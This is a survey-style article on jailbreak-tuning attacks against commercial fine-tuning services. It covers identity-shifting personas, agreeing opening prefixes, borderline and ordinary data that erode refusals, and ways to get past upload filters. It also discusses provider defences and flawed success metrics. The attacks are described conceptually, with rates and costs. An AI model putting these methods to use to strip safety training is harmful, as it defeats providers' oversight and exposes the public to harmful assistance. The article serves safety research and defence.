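# Jailbreak-tuning and identity-shifting attacks on commercial fine-tuning services

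## How fine-tuning services work and what they check

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. It computes them using numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a small set of examples to adapt it to a particular job, such as answering in a company's tone or always returning the same format. Companies that keep their models' weights secret sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the provider trains a private version of the model on them, and the customer sends requests to that version without seeing its weights.

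OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning on 22 August 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023). The first attack papers followed within months. In October, Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that a customer could use the service to remove most of the model's safety behaviour for less than 20 cents. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered fine-tuning or had announced plans to. OpenAI has since closed its service to new users.

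### What a refusal is

A model refuses when it declines to answer a request that safety training has taught it to treat as harmful. The first stage of training doesn't teach a model to refuse, because the model only learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, and text from the web contains plenty of answers to dangerous questions.

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests afterwards, and Qi and colleagues name two common techniques. In instruction tuning, the provider trains the model to reproduce good example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes the original model more likely to give the kind of answer people prefer. For example, if raters consistently prefer a polite refusal to instructions for a crime, the model becomes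 likely to refuse.

Refusal is therefore a learned behavior, stored in the same weights as everything else the model does, and the information the model withholds is still there. Stanford HAI notes that in the 2023 experiments, the tuned models answered kinds of harmful requests that the researchers had never trained them on, which suggests that fine-tuning uncovered existing abilities rather than taught new ones.

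### What the customer controls

The customer of a fine-tuning service chooses the examples and a few settings. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires a base model, a training file with at least 10 examples, and a choice of method for each job. When Qi and colleagues ran their experiments, the only training setting they could change was the number of epochs, or passes over the data. The provider decides the rest. According to *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, for example, Microsoft uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model.

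These limits define the threat model, which is what an attacker can and cannot do. The attacker is a customer who writes the training data, accepts the provider's training procedure and can question the finished model, but cannot read or edit the weights, change the training code or switch off the provider's checks. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this customer from someone who can edit weights directly, who slips bad samples into another party's training data, or who publishes a tampered add-on for others to download.

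Many experiments use open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, where the researcher also picks the learning rate and no provider inspects anything. These experiments can show why refusals disappear, but they are weaker evidence of what a customer can get past a commercial service. An honest customer has the same access as an attacker and may weaken refusals by accident.

### The training objective

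Each training example has three parts: a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation), a user message, and the answer that the customer wants. Qi and colleagues write supervised fine-tuning on such examples as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Here *m* is the number of examples, and *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ and *a*ᵢ are the system prompt, user message and answer of example *i*. The provider's safety-trained model has weights θ, and fine-tuning changes them by Δθ. The probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the customer's exact answer, given the system prompt and user message, is *p*.

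The negative logarithm turns that probability into a penalty, which is 0 if the model is certain to produce the answer, about 0.69 if the probability is one half, and about 4.6 if it is 1 in 100. Since the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its penalty is the sum of the tokens' penalties. Training adjusts Δθ in small steps to reduce the total.

Every term in this formula concerns an answer in the customer's file, and none rewards keeping refusals. If the file contains no harmful requests, two weight changes that fit its examples equally well receive the same total penalty, even if one leaves refusals intact and the other erases them. Refusals may still survive, because training starts from the safety-trained weights and may not move them far. If the file does contain harmful requests with compliant answers, giving up the refusals directly lowers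 the penalty.

### Four points at which a provider can intervene

The training objective offers no protection, so the provider has to supply it. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) covers defences at four stages: data upload, training, release of the trained model, and use of the model.

**Data upload.** When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, it passed training data through its Moderation API, a filter that developers can also call themselves, and through a second system powered by GPT-4. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a similar check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and the job fails if any such content exceeds a set severity. Customers cannot always tell why a file was rejected. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Fine-tuning blocked*, a developer says OpenAI rejected a file as unsafe for its newer models, although the same file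 had been used to train GPT-3.5 and the public filter had flagged none of its entries. This is one customer's account and does not show how accurate the check is, but it suggests that the check involved more than the public filter.

**Training.** The provider can add examples of refusals to every customer's data, so that the sum above includes terms that reward refusing. It can also penalise the new model for moving too far from the old one. Qi and colleagues point out that a provider of closed models can make such measures mandatory, since it runs the training itself.

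After training, the provider tests the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm instructions and threatening harassment, and blocks deployment if too many answers fail in any one category. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and withholds the model if its rate of harmful answers exceeds an acceptable level. Customers cannot change these thresholds.

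**Use.** Once the model is in service, a moderation filter can read the requests and the answers. Microsoft analyses both for harmful content.

The provider has different information at each point. At upload, it has the examples but no trained model, so it must guess what the model will do. At release, it has the model but sees only its answers to the provider's own test questions, which may not resemble the customer's. During use, it sees real requests but must run a check on every one. A defence's success at one point is therefore weak evidence that the provider will succeed at another. Li and colleagues divide the process more coarsely, into before, during and after tuning. They tested attacks from one phase against defences from another and found that the defences rarely worked.

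### Three kinds of dataset

Discussions of these attacks often run together three kinds of training data that pose quite different problems for a provider.

Identity-shifting data trains the model to call itself an obedient agent and to answer like one. No individual example contains anything openly harmful, and neither OpenAI's moderation filter nor a GPT-4 judge flagged any of the examples that Qi and colleagues wrote.

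An honest customer might upload ordinary or borderline data. Ordinary data includes general collections of questions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which developers use to make models more helpful. Borderline data touches sensitive subjects, but its answers are acceptable under the provider's policy. If training on either kind weakens the model's refusals, the effect may be unintended, though an attacker could also choose such data to cause it.

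Other attacks mix a small number of harmful examples that plainly break the rules into mostly harmless data. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, so it is wrong to call jailbreak-tuning an attack with harmless data. A perfect filter for harmful examples would stop the published version but let identity-shifting data through.

Qi and colleagues instead sort fine-tuning data into three categories by how visible the harm is: explicitly harmful data, which contains only harmful examples; implicitly harmful data, which consists of their identity-shifting examples; and benign data. They have no separate category for data that mixes harmful and ordinary examples.

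### Three measures, and why they do not compare

The **harmfulness rate** comes from Qi and colleagues, who assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories drawn from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 against the policy, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that receive a 5.

The **attack success rate** is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. Studies differ in what they count as a harmful answer and how many attempts the attacker gets.

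The **StrongREJECT score** comes from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted to measure whether an answer would actually help someone do harm:

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A judge model sets *refused* to 1 if the model refused and 0 if it didn't, then rates how specific and how convincing the response is from 1 to 5. The formula rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, as does a response that complies but has no substance.

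The three measures can give quite different results for the same responses. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 40, gives middling answers to 30 and full answers to 30. If the GPT-4 judge gives a 5 only to the full answers, the harmfulness rate is 30%. An attack success rate that counts every non-refusal is 60%. If the middling answers earn 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness, and the full answers earn 5 for both, the average StrongREJECT score is 0.45.

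Automatic judges also make errors. Souly and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 1,361 answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48 and the GPT-4 judge from the 2023 fine-tuning paper overstated it by 0.21, while their own rubric was off by about 0.01. Most of those answers came from prompt attacks, which reword the request to an unmodified model and often degrade its answers. The overstatement may be smaller for fine-tuned models, whose answers tend to stay coherent.

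An attack's measured success rate can vary widely with the definition of success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and in 2.7% when a judge model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

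Using the same judge everywhere does not cure this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 60% and 46%, because the judge errs in different directions on the two models. They wrote about prompt attacks, but the arithmetic holds for fine-tuned models too.

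The chance of a successful attack also depends on the number of attempts. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. A 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method had 392 tries per request and the other had one.

The results also depend on how the test is set up. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 before any tuning ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on the system prompt. Temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, has a larger effect on consistency. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, for one Llama model, the rate at which outcomes flipped between runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

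Results also vary by chance from one training run to the next. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained small open models several times on identical data with identical settings, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests fulfilled was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The most trustworthy figures are therefore differences between a model before and after tuning, measured within one study using the same requests, system prompt and judge. Even then, a difference of a few points from a single training run is weak evidence.

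## Identity-shifting data and agreeable opening phrases

In 2023, Qi and colleagues expected providers to build better filters for harmful training data and attackers to respond with data that passes those filters. They wrote identity-shifting data to test whether fine-tuning on such data would still stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

### The 2023 experiment

The dataset contains ten short conversations that the researchers wrote by hand. Each begins with a system prompt announcing the model's new identity. In half of them, the model describes itself as an agent that puts obedience to the user first. In the other half, the user sets a harmless task and the model carries it out after an affirmative prefix, a fixed phrase in which it agrees and repeats its new name. The new identity and the prefix both come from prompt attacks on unmodified models. Some of those attacks ask the model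 to play a character, and others push it to open its answer by agreeing.

Qi and colleagues trained two models on these conversations: GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model. They put their 330 harmful requests to each model before and after training. Every test used the system prompt from the training data and worded the request the way the training tasks were worded, so a test differed from a training example mainly in that the task was harmful. The harmfulness rate depended on how many times training passed over the ten examples:

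| Model | Before training | 3 passes | 5 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 7.3% | 49.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0% | 54.2% | 72.1% | 68.2% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of answers with the worst score rose from 0 to 24, then 162, then 288 out of 330. After five passes, the average answer scored 3.08 on the scale of 1 to 5. Since 49.1% of the answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.2, close to the score for a plain refusal. The model therefore mostly either refused or complied in full.

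Llama 2's safeguards failed after fewer passes than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but the two rows are not directly comparable. The researchers used all ten examples in each update of Llama 2's weights, so three passes meant three updates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI decides the size of the updates and the number in each pass. The drop in Llama 2's rate between five and ten passes is equivalent to 13 requests, and a different random seed alone could cause a difference of that size.

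The system prompt cannot explain the rise, because the models that had not been fine-tuned received it too. It often led them to refuse, and if anything it made GPT-3.5 Turbo more careful than the study's other system prompts did. Qi and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model to resist this kind of role-play, but fine-tuning on ten examples undid that resistance.

The prompt may still matter after training. The rates come from tests that repeated both the system prompt and the wording of the training data, so they don't show how the tuned models would answer a plainly worded request. An attacker can repeat both because the customer controls them, but a provider who tests the model with its own wording could see a lower rate.

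The figures also depend on the GPT-4 judge, which Souly and colleagues found to overstate harm. Qi and colleagues also searched GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers for refusal phrases, and by this method counted 10.6%, 46.7% and 83.9% as harmful after three, five and ten passes. The two methods agree to within four points, which is good evidence that the refusals disappeared. It is weaker evidence that each answer would have helped someone do harm, because the search does not distinguish useful answers from empty ones. Qi and colleagues do report that their tuned models could write high-quality harmful answers and remained capable at ordinary tasks.

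### The twenty-cent figure

In the body of the paper, Qi and colleagues report a cost below $0.20 for training on ten openly harmful examples, each pairing a harmful request with a harmful answer. Readers often attach this figure, the paper's best known, to the identity-shifting data. The abstract makes this mistake easy because it gives the price for ten "adversarially designed" examples, a description that fits both of the paper's small attack datasets. The paper gives no price for the identity-shifting data, but it was probably also low, since OpenAI charges by the amount of text trained on and the data is ten short conversations.

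The distinction matters to a provider because a good filter for harmful text could have stopped the attack with the published price.

Neither dataset was stronger on both models. After five passes over ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 88.8% with the openly harmful data and 49.1% with the identity-shifting data, while Llama 2 reached 50.0% and 72.1%, respectively. The tests used different system prompts, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. Still, an attacker could avoid harmful text altogether and get almost the same result on GPT-3.5 Turbo by training for longer, since the identity-shifting data reached 87.3% after ten passes.

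### How much the persona adds

Qi and colleagues' 2023 dataset combines the system prompt, the statements of identity and the affirmative prefix, so their result cannot show whether one of these or further training itself removed the refusals. A provider would want to know, because a persona is easy to spot in a training file, whereas many honest customers might want a polite opening phrase.

Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *No, of Course I Can!*, compared three versions of one dataset. They started from HelpSteer, a public collection of requests and answers for training assistants. They left the first version as it was. In the second, they put the same phrase of agreement before every answer. In the third, they added a system prompt announcing an obedient persona, together with a prefix in which the model names that persona. They trained three open-weight models on 5,000 examples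 of each version and tested them on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests that grew out of the 2023 work, with GPT-4o judging whether each answer was harmful. Without any added defences, the attack success rates were:

| Training data | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 34% | 60% |
| Prefix alone | 56% | 37% | 79% |
| Persona and prefix | 73% | 49% | 69% |

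Ordinary fine-tuning on the unmodified data caused most of the increase in harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered about 9% of the requests harmfully and Gemma-2-9B about 5%. The full persona version raised the rate by 64 percentage points on Llama and 44 on Gemma, of which the unmodified data alone accounts for 38 and 29 points.

Adding the prefix raised the rate by 9 points on Llama, 3 on Gemma and 19 on Mistral. Adding the persona as well raised it by another 17 points on Llama and 12 on Gemma, but lowered it by 10 on Mistral. With 300 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 4. The prefix could therefore have had no effect on Gemma. The other differences are larger than sampling error would usually produce, but results also vary between training runs. Fraser and colleagues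 reported a 9-point gap between seeds, which is about the size of the prefix's effect on Llama and of the drop from adding the persona on Mistral.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals without a persona. Adding one clearly weakened them further on two of the three models, but the result on the third doesn't support a general rule. The experiment didn't test the persona without a prefix, or conversations in which the model states who it is, as half of the 2023 examples do, so it measures the joint effect of a system prompt and a differently worded prefix. The results still suggest that a filter tuned to spot strange identities would miss much of the problem, since a fixed opening phrase, or nothing unusual at all, produces most of the effect. The opening words matter because a model that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way.

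The amount of training also matters. Kazdan and colleagues repeated the persona test on Llama-3-8B with smaller files. Ten examples left the rate at 8%, no higher than before training, while 100 raised it to 20% and 1,000 to 73%. With 5,000 examples, the rate was no higher than with 1,000. Ten openly harmful examples also had almost no effect in this setting. The ten examples of 2023 worked because the model was trained on them repeatedly, and perhaps because the researchers had written each one for the purpose, so the size of a file is a poor guide to its risk.

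### An objection from the order of the examples

Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Attack via Overfitting*, doubt that identity explains even the original result. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on the ten examples from 2023 and got an attack success rate of 78%. When they shuffled the examples and trained again, the rate fell to as little as 8%. Shuffling doesn't change the examples' content, so the order should matter little if the model were learning a new identity from them.

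The researchers propose that the attack works because of repetition. In the original order, the identity statements come first, and their answers are nearly alike. When the researchers reworded these answers to be less alike, the attack became much weaker, even though the persona was still there. This is their most telling test. The attack also weakened when they replaced the identity statements with additional harmless tasks, but an explanation based on identity would predict that too.

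The shuffling result is hard to explain. In the 2023 experiment on Llama 2, every update used all ten examples at once. Since the training objective is a sum over the examples, shuffling them could not have changed the outcome. Xie and colleagues say they used the same settings. Either their training took the examples in smaller groups, or something other than order caused the fall, such as variation between runs. The 8% figure is also their worst case. The same model reached 50% in their main comparison, which used shuffled examples throughout and a larger set of test requests.

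The objection weakens the claim that the model adopts a new identity in any deep sense, and it is consistent with the finding that a repeated opening phrase has an effect without a persona. It does not show what the identity statements contribute. If a provider trains a model on a suspicious file once and the result is harmless, that does not prove the file is safe.

### The GPT-4o retest of early 2025

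Providers had known about identity-shifting data for more than a year when Kazdan and colleagues tried it on GPT-4o. The researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune the model for one epoch on 1,000 examples of each version of their dataset, and again tested it on the 300 HEx-PHI requests.

The untouched model had an attack success rate of 8.6%, or about 26 harmful answers out of 300. After training, the rate was 1.3% (4 answers) for the persona version, 6% (18) for the prefix alone and 4.3% (13) for ordinary data. The drop for the persona version is too large to put down to chance in the sample of answers, but the drop of eight answers for the prefix is well within what chance would produce.

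The researchers guess that OpenAI moderated fine-tuned models more strictly than its standard ones. This would explain why all three rates were lower than the untouched model's, even though training on harmless data gives a model no obvious reason to refuse more. But the test counts only the answers that reach the customer, so it cannot distinguish between several possible safeguards. OpenAI could have blocked harmful answers after the model wrote them, or mixed examples of refusals into the training data, which sharply reduced the harm in the 2023 experiments. GPT-4o may also have been harder to shift in the first place, but that would explain only why the rates did not rise, not why they fell.

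The system prompt may also explain some of the persona version's fall to 1.3%, rather than any safeguard on fine-tuned models. In 2023, a prompt of this kind made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse everything before fine-tuning. The retest reports a single figure for GPT-4o without fine-tuning, with no separate measurement under the persona prompt, so the prompt's effect is unknown.

Too little training is a less likely explanation, because one pass over the same number of persona examples brought Llama-3-8B to 73%. It is still possible, since OpenAI controls the size of the updates and may have set them smaller. Only OpenAI, which can read the model's answers before any filter acts on them, could properly tell these explanations apart.

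If a filter on answers was responsible, the tuned model itself might have been as compromised as the open-weight ones, and anyone who bypassed the filter would have had access to it, whereas bypassing a filter would have exposed much less if the model's own refusals had held.

### Retests since

Later studies use the name of the 2023 attack for rather different data. For example, *Safety at One Shot* (2026), which proposes a way to repair fine-tuned models, includes a test case with 100 identity-shifting examples built from the Alpaca collection. Readers therefore need a description of the training file to interpret a result for "the identity attack".

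Xie and colleagues stayed closest to the original, using the ten examples from 2023 in shuffled order. They tested five OpenAI models on AdvBench, another public set of harmful requests. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, with a rubric that separates answers that merely appear compliant from those that would be of real use. The attack success rate was 48.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and much lower for the newer models: 19.23% for GPT-4o-mini, 17.50% for GPT-4.1-mini, 16.15% for GPT-4.1 and 11.15% for GPT-4o.

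Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models are harder to make obedient. That may be right, but the comparison includes no models without fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of each rate the training caused. The drop in GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 87.3% in 2023 doesn't measure progress either, because the order of the examples, the test requests and the judge had all changed.

The low rate for GPT-4o may also be less reassuring than it looks. Its answers scored an average of 3.15 out of 5. If success means a score above 3, the threshold the paper sets when it scores training data, then the 89% of answers that failed must have averaged at least 2.9, so hardly any can have received the lowest score. If so, GPT-4o had largely stopped giving the safest kind of answer, but what it wrote instead was seldom of much use to an attacker.

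The same study casts doubt on whether strict moderation fully explains the earlier GPT-4o result. After training on Alpaca's 52,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4o had an attack success rate of 39.62%, whereas Kazdan and colleagues measured 4.3% after 1,000 ordinary examples. The amount of training, the test requests and the judge all differ, and OpenAI may have changed its safeguards in between. But a filter that reliably caught harmful answers from fine-tuned models should have kept both rates low.

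In the most recent retest, *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (April 2026), Yoon, Jeung and colleagues rebuilt the identity-shifting and prefix data around ten harmless requests and trained GPT-4o and three GPT-4.1 models on that data. OpenAI's service accepted it for all four models, two and a half years after Qi and colleagues had reported the attack to the company. For the three GPT-4.1 models, the service rejected one other kind of harmless-looking dataset in the same study, so its checks were not limited to openly harmful text. The identity-shifting and prefix data were both substantially less effective than a newer attack with harmless data, which brought the four models to between 55% and 82%.

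The training method made a large difference when Yoon and colleagues applied the identity-shifting data to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. Before training, the model answered 11.33% of the test requests harmfully. Training all the weights raised this to 23.67%. Low-rank adaptation, the method Microsoft uses, raised it to 64.00% despite training far fewer weights. This is one model and one small dataset, so it does not show that low-rank adaptation is more dangerous in general, but providers should not assume that changing fewer weights protects refusals.

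These later attacks also reduce the model's ability. In tests by Yoon and colleagues, the identity-shifting data lowered GPT-4.1's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 79.98% to 74.22%. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest of the four models, fell from 82.49% to 1.67%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o fell from 33.33% to 8.00%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so many of GPT-4o's answers were probably no longer in the format the scoring expects, a likely side effect of training a model on one fixed opening. Qi and colleagues saw no comparable drop in 2023. A model in this state is less useful to someone who wants a capable assistant for harmful work, and a provider who compares ordinary test scores before and after training may notice the damage even without testing refusals.

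## Borderline and ordinary examples that weaken refusals

Providers can search a training file for the pattern left by a persona or a fixed opening phrase, but borderline and ordinary data often leave no such pattern. Providers also can't simply ban this data, because a clinic that wants an assistant for patients, or a school that wants a history tutor, might upload it in good faith.

### Acceptable answers to sensitive questions

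Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, tested how such data affects GPT-4 soon after OpenAI began offering fine-tuning for it. They drew two kinds of data from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions, many on sensitive subjects, with answers labelled safe or unsafe. One kind contained only answers labelled unsafe, and the other only answers labelled safe, such as a reply that rejects the premise of a prejudiced question. They also used 1,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 10,000 book passages, each split in two so that the model learned to continue the first half.

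They then put 520 harmful requests from AdvBench to each model and had GPT-4 score the answers by Qi and colleagues' method. The harmfulness rates were:

| Training data | Examples | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8% | 63.7% |
| Harmful answers | 10 | rejected | 89.6% |
| Harmful answers | 100 | rejected | 91.9% |
| Acceptable answers to sensitive questions | 100 | 71.2% | 78.5% |
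| Ordinary instructions | 1,000 | 1.3% | 87.1% |
| Book passages | 10,000 | 34.4% | 54.8% |
| Book passages, then ordinary instructions | 11,000 | 80.8% | 90.0% |

OpenAI's moderation filter worked in the sense that it rejected both harmful datasets for GPT-4 and accepted everything else, but GPT-4 still lost most of its refusals. After training on 100 acceptable answers, the number of responses with the worst score rose from about 4 to about 370 out of 520. The remaining responses averaged about 2.8 on the scale of 1 to 5, so many of those weren't plain refusals either. The judge tends to overstate harm, but it gave the worst score to only 0.8% of the untouched model's responses, so its bias can't account for a rise of this size.

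The subject of the examples seems to have mattered more than their number. Training on ten times as many ordinary instructions produced about three more harmful answers than no training at all, a difference that could easily be chance. A likely reason, given in *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is that a model can become more willing to answer harmful requests when it learns to answer harmless ones it would at first have refused. A provider could have blocked this dataset only by rejecting all data on sensitive subjects, which would also have excluded the clinic.

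The model trained on the book passages behaved differently, often repeating the question or answering evasively, which suggests that it had lost some of its helpfulness along with its refusals. Pelrine and colleagues guessed that ordinary instructions would restore the helpfulness without restoring the refusals, and a second round of training on Alpaca raised the rate from 34.4% to 80.8%. The same Alpaca examples had almost no effect on the original GPT-4. A provider that lets customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model therefore can't judge a job by its latest training file alone, and should compare the result with the original model rather than the version the job started from.

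All these rates come from tests with a prompt that pushed the models towards answering. Without it, the GPT-4 model that scored 80.8% scored only 3.5%. The prompt matters even more for GPT-3.5. With it, GPT-3.5 gave answers with the worst score to 63.7% of the requests before any fine-tuning, whereas Qi and colleagues had measured at most 5.5% with their own requests and prompts. That high starting rate left little refusal for fine-tuning to remove, and training on the book passages lowered the rate. The GPT-3.5 column is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning, and the GPT-4 column is much stronger.

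### The 340 examples that should have been caught

OpenAI's checks on GPT-4 had also let through the 340 examples used in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023), which were harmful rather than borderline. The researchers collected requests that broke OpenAI's usage policy and had an open-weight model without safeguards answer them. One researcher then read the answers and discarded every one that was not harmful, which left 340 pairs of requests and answers.

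The fine-tuned GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 56 of 59 test requests (94.9%), compared with 4 (6.8%) for the original model. Those four included tax advice and an article promoting gambling, and the researchers doubted that most of the four broke the policy. A person rather than a judge model rated the answers, and counted an answer as harmful even if it also tried to dissuade the user. With so few requests, the fine-tuned model's true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%.

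The test requests came from the same pool as the training requests, so the figure applies to requests similar to those used in training. The researchers also wrote 16 harder requests, on subjects such as malware and theft. The model answered 10 of them when asked directly and the other 6 after a longer conversation, a method that did not work on the original GPT-4.

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245. About $180 was for producing and sorting the data. The rest is a guess at the cost of training, because OpenAI had not yet published a price for fine-tuning GPT-4. The model's general ability hardly changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and the largest fall on any of the five tests was 3 points. An attacker would have kept a capable model, which is not true of some of the later identity-shifting attacks.

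The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI, which began to filter some harmful prompts, but their training set still passed when they wrote the paper. Pelrine and colleagues later found that OpenAI blocked it. The 94.9% is therefore evidence that the original filter was weak, not that innocuous data is dangerous. The improved filter still accepted the 100 acceptable answers, so it did not solve the separate problem of acceptable data weakening refusals.

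### Losses that nobody intended

An honest customer is more likely to upload a dataset like Alpaca or Dolly, which Qi and colleagues used to imitate ordinary business use. After they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on each for a single pass, with the system prompt unchanged, the harmfulness rate on 330 requests rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

Llama-2-7b-Chat started and ended lower, at 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. It reached 18.8% after training on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for answering questions about images. These losses are much smaller than those from the attack datasets, but they are still large for a customer who has no reason to expect any loss and may never test for one.

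In the experiment by Pelrine and colleagues, training on Alpaca barely weakened GPT-4's refusals, even though the test prompt made harmful answers more likely. This may be because they used only 1,000 examples. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on sets of 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples and had a separate model score how safe its answers were. The score fell from about 5 before training to 3.8 with the smallest set and −0.3 with the largest.

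The choice of model matters at least as much. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained several open-weight models on 10,000 Alpaca examples and tested them on HEx-PHI. The attack success rate rose from 5.86% to 14.83% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.69% to 51.38% for Qwen2.5-7B. A finding that a dataset is safe for one model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe for another.

Training settings can weaken refusals further. In Qi and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, higher learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally led to more harmful answers. More passes over the data did not always increase harmful answers, probably because a model that has memorised its training file also gives poor answers to harmful requests. Cautious defaults from the provider would protect customers who don't think to ask for safer settings.

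Refusals also weaken unevenly across subjects. Qi and colleagues found that they weakened most for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning, in both models and with every ordinary dataset. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, found marked increases in harmfulness for adult content, political campaigning, disinformation and phishing, but no significant change for physical harm. Both lists include political campaigning and deceiving people for money. A customer who tests a tuned model by asking it how to build a weapon could easily miss the damage.

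### Which ordinary examples do the most damage

Some ordinary examples seem to weaken refusals much more than others, so a customer may have options besides training on less data. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, summarise a 2024 study by Luxi He and colleagues that selected 100 harmless examples because their effect on the model resembled that of harmful ones. Training on them raised the attack success rate to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples from the same data. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions.

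Later studies similarly rank every example in a dataset by an estimate of how far it would push the model towards answering harmful requests. They then check the ranking by training separate models on the examples at either end. Zhang and colleagues did this with Dolly and Llama-3-8B, and tested the models on HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. The attack success rate was 3.5% before fine-tuning, 86.5% after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples, and 0% after training on the 1,000 safest. A random 1,000 gave 20%, though *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports 39.25% for the same model and dataset.

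A provider or customer would like to recognise the risky examples by eye, and the studies do describe them:

- **Long, point-by-point answers.** Li, Li and colleagues found this format in 516 to 872 of the 1,000 riskiest Alpaca examples, depending on the model, against 276 in an average thousand. The risky answers were also about two and a half times as long as usual.
- **Open-ended questions.** In Dolly, Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and general questions were over-represented among the riskiest examples. Classification, and questions whose answer is in a supplied text, dominated the safest. The pattern held for all three models they tested.
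- **Failed tool use and arithmetic told as a story.** Reddy and colleagues ranked Tulu 3, a public training collection of 939,343 examples. In its mathematics data, the risky examples more often contained error messages from code that had failed to run, or sums worked through in prose instead of algebra. Simple coding tasks also ranked as risky. The researchers call these patterns suggestive, not established.

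Reddy and colleagues' suspicion that direct answers do more harm than elaborate ones is hard to reconcile with the finding about long answers, and the risky examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 main parts of Tulu 3. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that training on very short answers can also weaken refusals. Answer length is therefore not a reliable sign of whether an example will weaken refusals.

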